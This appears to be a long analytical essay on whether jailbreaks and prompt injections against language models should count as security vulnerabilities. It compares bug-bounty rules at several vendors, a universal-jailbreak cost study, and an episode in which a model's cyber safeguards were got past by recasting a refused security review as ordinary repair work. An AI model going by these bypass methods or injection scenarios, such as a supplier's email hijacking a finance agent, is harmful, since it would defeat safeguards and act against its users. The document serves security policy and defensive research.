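It is still reasonable to expect every useful model to have some jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls this likely for universal jailbreaks. Even so, Vassilev advises vendors to search constantly for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He compares undiscovered jailbreaks to zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that defenders don't yet know about. His aim is to make finding the next jailbreak require more resources than attackers have.

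### The comparison with injection flaws

If a flaw that nobody can fully fix isn't a vulnerability, some familiar vulnerabilities may not count either. In SQL injection, a web application inserts a visitor's text into a database command, and a visitor who types the right characters can change the command. NVIDIA argues for its own position using a variant of this attack, in which the attacker extracts data one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed the text on.

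Programmers have known how to prevent SQL injection for decades, but new applications are still vulnerable to it, and no one expects to eliminate it entirely. Vendors still accept each case as a vulnerability, give it a number and fix it. A particular jailbreak can likewise be a vulnerability even though jailbreaks will always exist.

A supporter of exclusion can reply that each case of SQL injection can be fixed completely. Once the application sends the command and the visitor's text separately, nothing the visitor types into that input can change the command. A vendor that blocks one jailbreak can't be sure that a different wording will fail. This difference is real, and it is the best argument for exclusion.

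Vendors report that repairs can block a known jailbreak. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark while the safeguards were on. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, the model solved none with the same jailbreak. With blocking switched off, the model scored 83.0% with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability.

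Microsoft handled a jailbreak it calls Skeleton Key much like a conventional flaw. It told other AI providers about the technique through responsible disclosure, added detection for models on its Azure service and updated the software behind its Copilot assistants.

Both companies made a limited change in response to a known attack, and OpenAI tested the result. Such a change is a discrete fix if the flaw is the reported technique, but not if the flaw is the model's general openness to persuasion. Conventional patches also sometimes stop only the reported attack, and vendors then accept the next variant as a new finding, although the next variant is usually much easier to find for a jailbreak than for a conventional vulnerability.

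### How much resistance varies between models

NVIDIA's second test question is whether a problem is particular to one model. The most direct evidence on this comes from FAR.AI's July 2026 study of four leading models, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). Some of the study's 67 techniques carry the harmful request and others disguise or reinforce it, and they combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500, for a total of 1,500.

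To reduce the number of runs, the team tested the attacks in stages. It used 360 harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The team first tried each attack on eight requests in an area. If the attack succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in the area. An attack that succeeded on at least three-quarters of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak.

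| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | Universal jailbreaks from the expert's choices | Average spend per jailbreak in random search | Estimated cost of finding one, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every area |
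| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every area |

The two cost columns measure different things. The $58 and $278 are the team's spending on its random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The last column estimates the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, and so screens attacks cheaply, confirms the promising ones and stops at the first success. The difference can be large. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the price of breaking Grok in the cyber area, while the estimate for a single attacker is $206. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried. The $14,200 is a lower bound. If a universal jailbreak exists, the team is 95% confident that finding it by this method would cost at least that much.

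Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks in plain chat, without tools. Attacks that adapt to the model's responses can work better against well-defended models, but the team excluded them because they cost too much to run at that scale. In pricing the attacks, they assumed that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Their automated scoring also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a hand-labelled sample, so their counts are probably too low.

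Other testers broke models that had withstood FAR.AI's attacks. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing. It often developed them within hours, and some kept working throughout long tasks that used tools. OpenAI says it has worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks, and UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Its testers had help that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy and live feedback on what the classifiers flagged. The Decoder reports that UK AISI also took six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, a model for which Timm and colleagues had found none. So a price above $14,200 applies to a search with known techniques and is a poor guide to what a skilled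 team with inside information would need.

Even with these limits, the study weakens NVIDIA's claim that a record for one model would only restate a problem common to all. A notice that an easy, known attack works on one model and fails on another would help someone choose a model for a finance agent. The differences also depend on what developers have chosen to defend. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a FAR.AI talk, says that breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests, and attributes the gap to companies' investment. FAR.AI didn't test fraud, but breaking a model's refusal to forge invoices would probably take closer to ten minutes than five hours.

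The study also gives some support to those who would exclude jailbreaks. FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defence, but Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, so a vendor can't issue them as a patch the week after a report.

### Counting every bypass as a vulnerability

People who judge a jailbreak by its mechanism argue from ordinary security practice. A researcher who gets past a login check has found a vulnerability even if the account behind it is empty. By the same reasoning, a researcher who gets past a refusal has defeated something the vendor built to stop people. 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bounty program, takes this approach. Its *Guardrail Jailbreak* classifies a direct attack on a model's safety mechanisms under "security boundary", with low severity, and states that the attack needs no tools or access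 to outside systems.

Judging a jailbreak by its mechanism avoids two problems with the impact criterion. The vendor records a bypass found in a chat window before anyone connects the model to tools. The finder has to show only that the model did something it normally refuses to do, not what the bypass might make a customer's agent do.

Judging by mechanism can count harmless bypasses as vulnerabilities, because vendors deploy controls for many reasons and some of what they block is harmless. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and admits they can get in the way of ordinary users. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin. A biology student who rephrases an innocent question until the classifier lets it through has defeated a control, but it would be strange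 to call this a security vulnerability. The finding would not qualify under the CVE rules because it has no security impact.

Judging a jailbreak by whether it bypasses a control also favors vendors with fewer safeguards. A company that trains its model to refuse nothing cannot receive a jailbreak report, while a careful company that adds safeguards gives researchers more to bypass. It is also not always clear what a vendor regards as a control. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, found that only 18% explicitly address AI security. This test works better if it covers only controls that the vendor has publicly promised to maintain, but a vendor could then avoid reports by promising less.

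The case for judging by mechanism depends largely on whether a refusal is a security boundary, which security engineers generally define as a line between parties with different rights that a product commits to enforcing, such as the line between two users' accounts. Most refusals don't fit this definition, because they apply to everyone equally and the developer expects some attempts to get through. Microsoft defines a jailbreak as a technique that can make guardrails fail, and says that the harm depends on which guardrail failed. OpenAI's cyber safeguards are closer to a boundary because they restrict some sensitive capabilities to security professionals who have verified their identity. A jailbreak can therefore give an unverified user capabilities reserved for others, which resembles unauthorised access, although OpenAI hasn't promised that the safeguards will hold. A refusal that applies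 to everyone, like the one against forged invoices, is better understood as a safeguard that makes abuse harder.

### Both versions on the four deployments

The attacker uses the same bypass in all four invoice deployments, so under each version, the verdict on the bypass itself is the same in every deployment. Under the excluding version, something else in the agent can still count as a flaw.

| Deployment | Impact criterion | Mechanism criterion, excluding version | Mechanism criterion, including version |
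|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window with no tools | No | No | Yes |
| Agent using the requester's own mailbox | No, unless impact includes deceiving people outside the product | No | Yes |
| Finance agent; an employee without billing rights types the bypass | Yes | Bypass: no. Missing permission check: yes | Yes |
| Finance agent; the bypass arrives in a supplier's email | Yes | Bypass: no. Agent's design: disputed | Yes |

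The chat window and mailbox cases count as vulnerabilities only under the including version. The bypass gives the attacker no new rights in either case, so the argument for calling it a vulnerability depends on the refusal being a control worth protecting for its own sake. If one accepts that argument, 0DIN's low severity rating seems about right.

The excluding version handles the case of the employee without billing rights well, because the missing permission check is a conventional flaw that can be fully fixed. Supporters of the impact criterion also call this a vulnerability. The practical difference is who receives the report, which goes to the agent's developer under the excluding version.

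The supplier's email is a much harder case for people who don't count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, because no permission check is missing. They could blame the agent's design, but no complete repair would leave the agent as useful. If they insist that a vulnerability must be completely repairable, they have to say that an outsider billed a customer through the company's own system without exploiting one, which few security teams would accept. They could avoid that conclusion by accepting a partial repair, such as human approval for each invoice, but they would then give up the main reason for excluding jailbreaks.

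The including version gives a simple answer in this case only because the model would normally refuse the request. Suppose the supplier's email asks for an invoice that looks routine, so the model has no reason to refuse. The agent issues the invoice and the customer pays. The loss is the same, but the attacker has not overcome a refusal, so there is no jailbreak to report. The vendor would have to accept the finding as a prompt injection. To see why it matters, the vendor would have to look at what the injection let the outsider do.

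## How bounty programs draw the line

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their bounty programs but accept attacks in which an outsider's text makes an agent act against its user. The model may have failed in much the same way in both cases.

A bounty program's payment rules don't quite define what counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft pays nothing for low-severity flaws in its Copilot assistant, though it classifies them as vulnerabilities, and OpenAI runs a second program for problems that may not count as vulnerabilities. A company can also exclude a kind of report because another team deals with it or because its staff couldn't keep up with the volume, so its reasons for excluding reports matter as much as the list of what it excludes.

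### Google's eight categories

Google opened its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. It had handled AI reports under a program for product abuse since 2023, and the managers in charge admitted that the scope "wasn't always clear", as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google now pays for attacks that:

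- change a victim's account or data;
- leak sensitive information without the user's approval;
- copy a model's parameters;
- persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment;
- extract data in other ways;
- turn on server-side features without authorisation;
- cause a persistent denial of service;
- plant web code on a Google-branded site, where it persists, reaches other users and makes for convincing phishing.

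Google calls an attack that changes a victim's account or data a rogue action, and it requires "a clear security impact".

Every item on the list describes a result rather than a technique. This probably explains why SecurityWeek lists prompt injection among the exclusions while TechRadar lists it among the vulnerabilities that Google covers. An injection seems to earn nothing by itself but can earn the top award if it leads to a rogue action. As an example of a rogue action, the news site OODA Loop cites an earlier flaw that let a poisoned Google Calendar event open someone's smart shutters and turn off the lights.

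The reward depends on the product as well as the damage. Google pays up to $20,000 for a rogue action in a flagship product, such as Search, the Gemini apps or the core Workspace applications, and up to $15,000 for one in a standard product, such as AI Studio or the coding agent Jules. For leaks of sensitive data, it pays up to $15,000 in both flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in its other products. The widely reported $30,000 is the maximum after bonuses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* calls it a base reward in its opening line, but later gives the correct base of $20,000.

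Google does not pay for jailbreaks. In the text that TechRadar quotes, Google asks people to report them through each product's feedback function instead of the bounty program, although OODA Loop summarised the program as offering money for "prompt injections, jailbreaks, and alignment issues". Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), writing for Google in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, give two reasons. The feedback function records details that the safety teams need for a diagnosis, such as the model version and the user's context, and the remedy for jailbreaks is "long-term, model-wide safety training".

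The first reason is weak, because a bounty program can collect the same details. In Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, researchers type a short command to get their conversation's number and include it in the report. The second reason is stronger, because a bounty panel pays for one report at a time, and Google may need many examples of jailbreaks before it retrains a model.

### What changed after 2023

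Google sorted its 2023 criteria by technique, in a table with headings for prompt attacks, training data extraction, model manipulation, adversarial perturbation (small changes to an input that make a model misread it) and model theft. Under each heading, Google listed scenarios it would or wouldn't accept.

The effect on a victim already decided most of these cases. Google accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account. It rejected jailbreaks that produced forbidden content "in your own session", listing them in the same row as factual errors. Even a backdoor hidden in one of Google's own models qualified only if someone used the model's output to change a victim's account or data. The 2025 rules therefore kept much of the old line but made it easier to find, because a researcher no longer has to choose a technique before looking up the result.

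Two of the 2023 scenarios fit this pattern less neatly. Google excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible, such as answering a dangerous question whose answer was online. This is a test of capability gain, so a jailbreak that gave an attacker something new could have qualified under it alone. But Google also excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session, which ruled out most such cases.

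Google also accepted inputs that reliably made a "security control" misclassify something, provided an attacker could exploit the mistake. A malware filter would be one example. This is close to treating the defeat of a control as enough for a vulnerability, but Google also wanted to see what the attacker gained. A safeguard classifier is arguably a security control too, and Google's table did not include a reason why fooling one should count differently from fooling a malware filter.

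Google also pays more than it did under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which set awards from $100 to $13,337 on a grid of impact and probability. Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss and other harm, and the number of users at risk. Probability covered what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and how likely the victim was to notice. A finding that scored low on both earned only a public credit.

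In the first year, Google received over 140 reports about generative AI and paid out more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, roughly the same share as in Google's other bounty programs. AI reports therefore seem about as useful as other reports when jailbreaks are out of scope, but we can't tell from this figure how useful jailbreak reports would have been. Researchers filed more than 70 AI reports and earned over $400,000 at an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

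### Microsoft's two lists

Microsoft lists security vulnerabilities and content issues in one document, but gives severity ratings only to the vulnerabilities. Most of the ratings depend on whose data or rights the attacker gains access to.

| Finding | How Microsoft classifies it |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection that takes another user's data, or uses that user's privileges, with no action by the user | Critical |
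| The same injection, if the user has to click something | Important |
| Copying a confidential model by studying its answers | Critical |
| Recovering another user's confidential input | Important |
| Reconstructing confidential training data | Important |
| Working out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Extracting a system prompt | Not a vulnerability |
| Weapons information that is not readily available to the public | Content issue, no severity |
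| Output that greatly reduces the effort or expertise a crime requires | Content issue, no severity |

Microsoft classifies the reconstruction of training data as a security vulnerability and rates it from low to important according to how confidential the data is. This is hard to reconcile with excluding jailbreaks because they exploit learned behaviour, since a model that reveals its training data has also learned to do so, and the attacker uses only the ordinary interface. NVIDIA put memorised training data in the same group as jailbreaks when it argued against giving models CVE numbers.

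For content reports, Microsoft decides only whether the report is in scope for investigation. It considers how detailed the model's answer is, how easily someone could find the information elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the product. The content categories include hate speech, self-harm, election misinformation, weapons and crime. A forged invoice made in a chat window would fit best under "malicious uses", but would probably be out of scope because almost anyone can already make one.

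The Copilot bounty program pays only for the security list. Awards run from $250 to $30,000, and a finding must be at least moderate in severity. For a critical flaw, Microsoft pays up to $8,000 if it is "inference manipulation", the category that contains prompt injection, and up to $30,000 if it is conventional code injection. Microsoft rates severity by impact, but the award also depends on the mechanism. A finder may be able to avoid the lower rate, since Microsoft pays the highest award for which a report qualifies. For example, if a prompt injection exposes another user's data, the finder could argue that it is also an information disclosure, which pays up to $12,000.

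In late 2024, Microsoft paid up to $30,000 for inference manipulation and nothing for moderate findings. It has since cut the top award and begun paying smaller sums for moderate findings.

Microsoft has also reworded its exclusion for attacks that affect only the attacker. The older version excluded injections that influenced only decisions affecting the attacker, or that produced content shown only to the attacker. The current version excludes injections with no "security impact" on other users. The older exclusion would not have covered the agent that emails a forged invoice from the requester's own mailbox, because the customer sees the invoice. Under the current wording, the finder also has to show that a deceptive email harms the customer's security, which is hard when the customer's mail system worked as intended.

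A researcher who jailbreaks an OpenAI model through Copilot may have no bounty to claim from either Microsoft or OpenAI. Microsoft excludes vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models and asks researchers to report them directly to OpenAI, whose public programs for safety problems exclude jailbreaks. The researcher can still report the output to Microsoft as "AI derived harm", and Microsoft may investigate it without paying.

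Bounty rules can also exclude agents that customers build. From 17 February to 18 March 2026, Microsoft ran a bounty on Microsoft 365 Copilot for participants in a live hacking event. It excluded vulnerabilities in a "user-created agent" with an insecure design or implementation. If a company builds a finance agent that doesn't check the requester's billing rights, Microsoft can reasonably say that the company should fix it. But the company may have no bounty program, or even an address for reporting the flaw. Zenity Labs' replica of the McKinsey agent was also user-created, so a similar demonstration could have been ineligible unless the researchers traced the flaw to Microsoft's platform.

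### OpenAI's separate program for safety

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing Security Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The safety program takes reports of serious risks of abuse or harm, including ones the security program would not count as vulnerabilities. The teams behind both programs sort the reports and can move them from one to the other.

OpenAI's first category for agents covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The attack has to work at least 50% of the time. This threshold addresses a problem that Google described in 2024. When staff can't reproduce a reported attack, they don't know whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake, or the attack works only once in a hundred attempts.

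The threshold helps staff reproduce an attack in a few attempts. If attempts are independent, an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five tries. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance, and staff would need around 345 tries to reach 97%.

The threshold is much less useful as a measure of danger. If an injection works 5% of the time, an attacker who emails it to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail can expect to hijack about 50 agents. OpenAI would not have to accept a report of that injection under this category. A vendor could instead ask the finder for the number of attempts and the success rate, and then decide how much testing the possible damage justifies.

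OpenAI also accepts reports of harmful actions by its agents when no third party has attacked anyone. One category covers an agent that performs a prohibited action on OpenAI's own website at scale. Another covers any other potentially harmful action, provided the report shows "plausible and material harm". These categories are wider than Google's rogue actions category because the finder doesn't have to identify a victim whose account or data has changed. For example, a finder could report that an agent deleted its own user's files after an ordinary request, without showing that an attacker was involved.

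If a user can reach features, data or functions beyond their authorised permissions, OpenAI wants the report sent to its Security Bug Bounty. Its safety program covers related problems, such as ways to evade an account suspension or get past controls on automated use. OpenAI seems to reserve the security program for access that its permissions are supposed to prevent, and to treat attempts to avoid its enforcement measures as abuse.

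OpenAI's position on jailbreaks is ambiguous. It says that jailbreaks are out of scope for the program, but it also excludes general bypasses of its content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. The second exclusion would be unnecessary if every jailbreak were already out of scope. A researcher who jailbreaks an agent into doing serious damage could therefore cite the narrower exclusion and report the damage as a harmful action, and OpenAI could decline the report by citing the broader one.

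### The four invoice deployments under both sets of rules

Google and OpenAI pay for flaws in their own products, so the comparison below assumes that each company built the agent itself.

| Deployment | Google's AI program | OpenAI's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window with no tools | Out of scope; report through product feedback | Out of scope |
| Agent using the requester's own mailbox | Probably out of scope | Unclear |
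| Finance agent; an employee without billing rights types the bypass | Probably in scope as a rogue action | In scope for the Security Bug Bounty |
| Finance agent; the bypass arrives in a supplier's email | In scope as a rogue action | In scope for the Safety Bug Bounty if it works at least half the time |

In the chat window, the model writes the text of an invoice for the person who asked for it. Google would treat this as a content problem and OpenAI as a jailbreak with no demonstrated harm.

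Google and OpenAI could reach different decisions when an agent sends a fraudulent message from the requester's own mailbox. The message changes nothing in the customer's account or data, so the attack doesn't fit Google's description of a rogue action. It doesn't fit Google's phishing category either, because that category requires web code on one of Google's sites. A finder could argue to OpenAI that the agent took a harmful action, but OpenAI could fairly reply that the agent added no material harm to what the requester could have done by hand.

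The employee without billing rights causes a false entry in their employer's ledger. The employer is the victim, and its data has changed, so the case fits Google's top category unless Google reads "victim" to mean only another individual user. The classification may not matter much to the finder because, according to Google, as quoted by SecurityWeek, one panel reviews all the rewards and pays the highest amount available under either the abuse rules or the security rules. Under OpenAI's rules, the report belongs in the security program because the employee used a function beyond their permissions. Google and OpenAI could each accept the report without deciding whether the flaw is the jailbreak or the missing permission check.

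The supplier's email is the clearest case under both sets of rules, because an outsider has changed the company's records through an agent that was working for somebody else. If the agent were part of a flagship Google product, the finder could expect a base award of up to $20,000. Microsoft would probably rate the same attack important rather than critical, because the employee first has to ask the agent to go through the mail.

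### Why a victim matters more than a fix

Google's remark about long-term training suggests that companies exclude jailbreaks because they can't repair them with a discrete fix. For problems outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers a reward case by case if the flaw offers a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

All three companies accept prompt injections that harm another user, even though no vendor can promise that its model will ignore every hostile instruction in an email. The lack of a discrete fix therefore can't be the main reason for their exclusions. OpenAI mentions discrete steps only for findings outside its listed categories, so a hijacked agent qualifies even if OpenAI has no complete fix for it.

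Google has also paid for reports of problems that it didn't expect to fix completely. Its rules for abuse reports explained that a security vulnerability has a loophole that needs fixing, while an abuse risk is often inherent in a useful feature. One example was changing a business's Google Maps rating with a large number of fake reviews. Google can't stop people from writing reviews, but it can make large-scale manipulation harder. It accepted such reports when a flaw in design or implementation could lead to significant harm. A jailbreak that lets one person produce thousands of fraudulent messages is similar in many ways, so the lack of a complete fix doesn't explain why Google would pay for one and not the other.

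Whether there is a victim other than the requester explains the decisions better. It explains why programs pay when a supplier's email hijacks an agent but not when a user makes a chatbot write something offensive. Staff who assess reports can also apply this test fairly easily, by checking whether another person's account, data or money is affected. They don't have to estimate what a stranger might do with a piece of text.

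This test leaves out people who never use the product, such as patients at a hospital attacked with ransomware that a jailbroken chatbot wrote. OpenAI's category for harmful actions would cover some such cases if an agent carried out the attack itself, but not if the user ran the code elsewhere.

A discrete fix is still useful because it lets a vendor know when its work on a report is finished. Microsoft applied a related test in its Microsoft 365 program, where it excluded flaws it could address by updating the documentation alone. It also typically declines to pay for vulnerability patterns that it is already trying to mitigate broadly. Microsoft thus avoids paying for more variants of a known problem, but this could discourage researchers from testing whether the mitigation works.

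Some jailbreaks would pass a reasonable version of this test, such as the one OpenAI blocked by changing the safeguards on GPT-5.6. A company could accept only the jailbreaks that can be fixed this way, but its engineers would have to investigate each one to find out whether it qualifies, so the blanket exclusion takes less work.

### Programs that pay for dangerous jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic make exceptions for jailbreaks that could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns, which researchers apply to join, on particular types of harm, including biological risks from ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* lists an Anthropic campaign from August 2024 offering up to $15,000 for each new universal jailbreak that drew out detailed answers about cybersecurity or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN)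 weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic ran another campaign for about a week, offering up to $25,000 for CBRN jailbreaks.

These campaigns avoid several of the problems Google cited when it excluded jailbreaks. A campaign on biological weapons starts from a harm the company has already judged serious, so nobody has to show damage to an account. Anthropic also excluded most trivial variations by asking for new and universal jailbreaks, although its staff still had to decide what counted as new.

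A fixed set of questions also gives the finder a clear target. Anthropic included a specific question about biological weapons on a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks, and a report could succeed only if the model answered it. Refusals normally lack an exact specification, and the question supplies part of one. However, a jailbreak may work on the test question but fail on others, or fail on the test question and still be dangerous.

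In 2024, Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other problems outside its bounty program. It hoped to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates. A grant pays for a researcher's time, so Google could fund the work without first setting a price for each jailbreak.

In 2026, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, for possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Its announcement offers to review reports and mentions no payment. To show what a meaningful jailbreak would unlock, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

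- Prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware or moving stolen data, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk uses, such as writing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it. Security professionals do this work too, but Anthropic expects to block it until it can better identify trustworthy users.
- Low-risk uses, such as scanning public systems, many of which Anthropic allows and many of which it blocks as a safety margin.
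- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws and analysing logs, which the classifiers should allow.

The list addresses the objection that not every bypass should count as a vulnerability. A student who gets past the classifier to ask about a public scanning tool has crossed only the safety margin, while a jailbreak that reliably produces working ransomware has defeated the purpose of the safeguard. Anthropic also distinguishes ordinary searches for software flaws from searches that find flaws other widely available models would miss. The same jailbreak could therefore matter less once competing models catch up, and Anthropic's proposed severity scale accounts for this capability gain over other models.

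The forged invoice would not qualify for the Fable program. Anthropic places fraud and scams without a cyber element outside the scope of its cyber classifiers, though a separate classifier may block some of them. Even a universal method for making Fable forge invoices would therefore fall outside the program. Companies have opened these programs for capabilities they consider especially useful to skilled attackers or think could cause catastrophic harm, and ordinary fraud fits neither category, even if it happens far more often.

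Both companies can reward researchers for dangerous content jailbreaks without deciding whether those jailbreaks are vulnerabilities. Anthropic also runs a regular security bounty, and OpenAI kept its private campaigns separate from its public program. This weakens one practical argument for a wider definition, that vendors will ignore anything they don't classify as a vulnerability. The argument still applies to jailbreaks outside the types of harm the companies chose.

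### Two reports that vendors declined

Microsoft's published rules support its decision to dismiss John Russell's report of an exposed system prompt in Copilot. In late 2024, Microsoft excluded attacks in which a model "supposedly" leaked its prompt, and the same line excluded attacks in which a model only appeared to run code. Some caution is sensible because a model can generate a convincing fake prompt, which means the finder's screenshot may prove very little.

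But that is a reason to check whether the leak is genuine, which Microsoft can do by comparing the output with the real prompt. Its current rule excludes genuine leaks too. Since Microsoft's own red team has found such leaks useful, Russell had reason to think the exposure deserved a record.

Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them, so an attacker gains nothing from a leak. Under its 2023 criteria, Google accepted the extraction of a system prompt only when the prompt contained sensitive information. Microsoft's blanket exclusion is simpler, but Google's rule applies the impact criterion better, because a prompt that contains a customer's details is more valuable to an attacker than one that tells the model to be polite.

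The vendor declined Tenable's report about GitHub Copilot Chat by pointing to another control, Workspace Trust. There is a case for this, since a product should get credit for all its controls, and a finder who ignores one may overstate the danger. But a control helps only if it works when people use the product as they normally do. Developers often open projects that strangers wrote, and they may mark a project as trusted just to get on with their work.

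Microsoft excludes Copilot findings that depend on "extensive or unlikely user actions", and a similar test would help here. The vendor has a good case for declining the report if developers rarely trust an unfamiliar project, but if they do so routinely, the attack remains practical despite the control. The vendor is better placed than Tenable to find out how often this happens, because it can study how people use its product.

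## Scoring a jailbreak: the technique or what the attacker gains

A bounty panel can reject a jailbreak without assessing its danger. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic had to assess the danger of one bypass, and they disagreed completely. The dispute took Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks, and Anthropic and other large developers then began drafting shared scales for rating jailbreaks.

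Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards that blocked the most dangerous uses.

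Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share a report on a jailbreak of Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

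### How severe was the Fable bypass?

Administration officials considered the bypass a threat to national security. They told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. One official told Axios that the government didn't regard other companies' models as similar threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a bypass is as serious as the capability it unlocks.

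In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic judged a bypass by what the researchers had gained from it. The method led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into its classifiers' safety margin of probably harmless requests.

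Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen it. By her account, the researchers tested Fable on open-source code with published vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems. It helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work, and they then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, by hand and in several steps. Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model to find a bug, fix it and check the fix.

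Fortune (2026), however, reports that she found the jailbreak easy and thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. That judgement about severity is easier to defend than the claim that there was no bypass. Fable had refused one request and then helped with another that led to much the same information. Anthropic agrees that the technique unlocked something its safeguards were meant to block, although it considers the behaviour routine defensive work.

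The exploit demonstration is harder to call routine, because Anthropic's list of cyber uses puts exploit development in the high-risk group. Moussouris describes scripts that test patches. The same code may be both an exploit and a patch test, because a script often has to attempt an attack to find out whether a patch stops it. Even if the code belonged in the high-risk group, an attacker could have got it from Haiku, so a rating based on the type of output would be higher than one based on what the attacker gained.

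Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have produced on harder tasks. If weaker models can find every flaw in a test, the test can't show whether a jailbroken Fable would have found more. Testing the officials' claim would require using the technique to look for flaws that only a Mythos-level model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability of that kind, but its published comparison covers only the tasks in the report, and the company had an obvious interest in the result.

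The controls are a poor measure of how severe officials thought the jailbreak was, because officials may also have been punishing Anthropic for seeming too slow to respond. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Sources close to Anthropic replied that officials had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat, and that it had never refused to fix anything.

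### The classifier fix and who checked it

Although Anthropic considered the bypass minor, it trained a new safeguard classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. At that rate, one attempt in a thousand would get through, instead of up to one in a hundred.

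The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber says that CAISI also independently verified the figure of over 99%. Anthropic's statement doesn't say that, and CAISI could have tested the safeguards and found them strong without reproducing that rate, so the figure is best treated as Anthropic's own. CAISI's involvement still adds some credibility, because it belongs to the department that had imposed the controls.

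Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, which seems to have been wrong, at least for the reported technique. She also predicted that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. That seems to have been right, since Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

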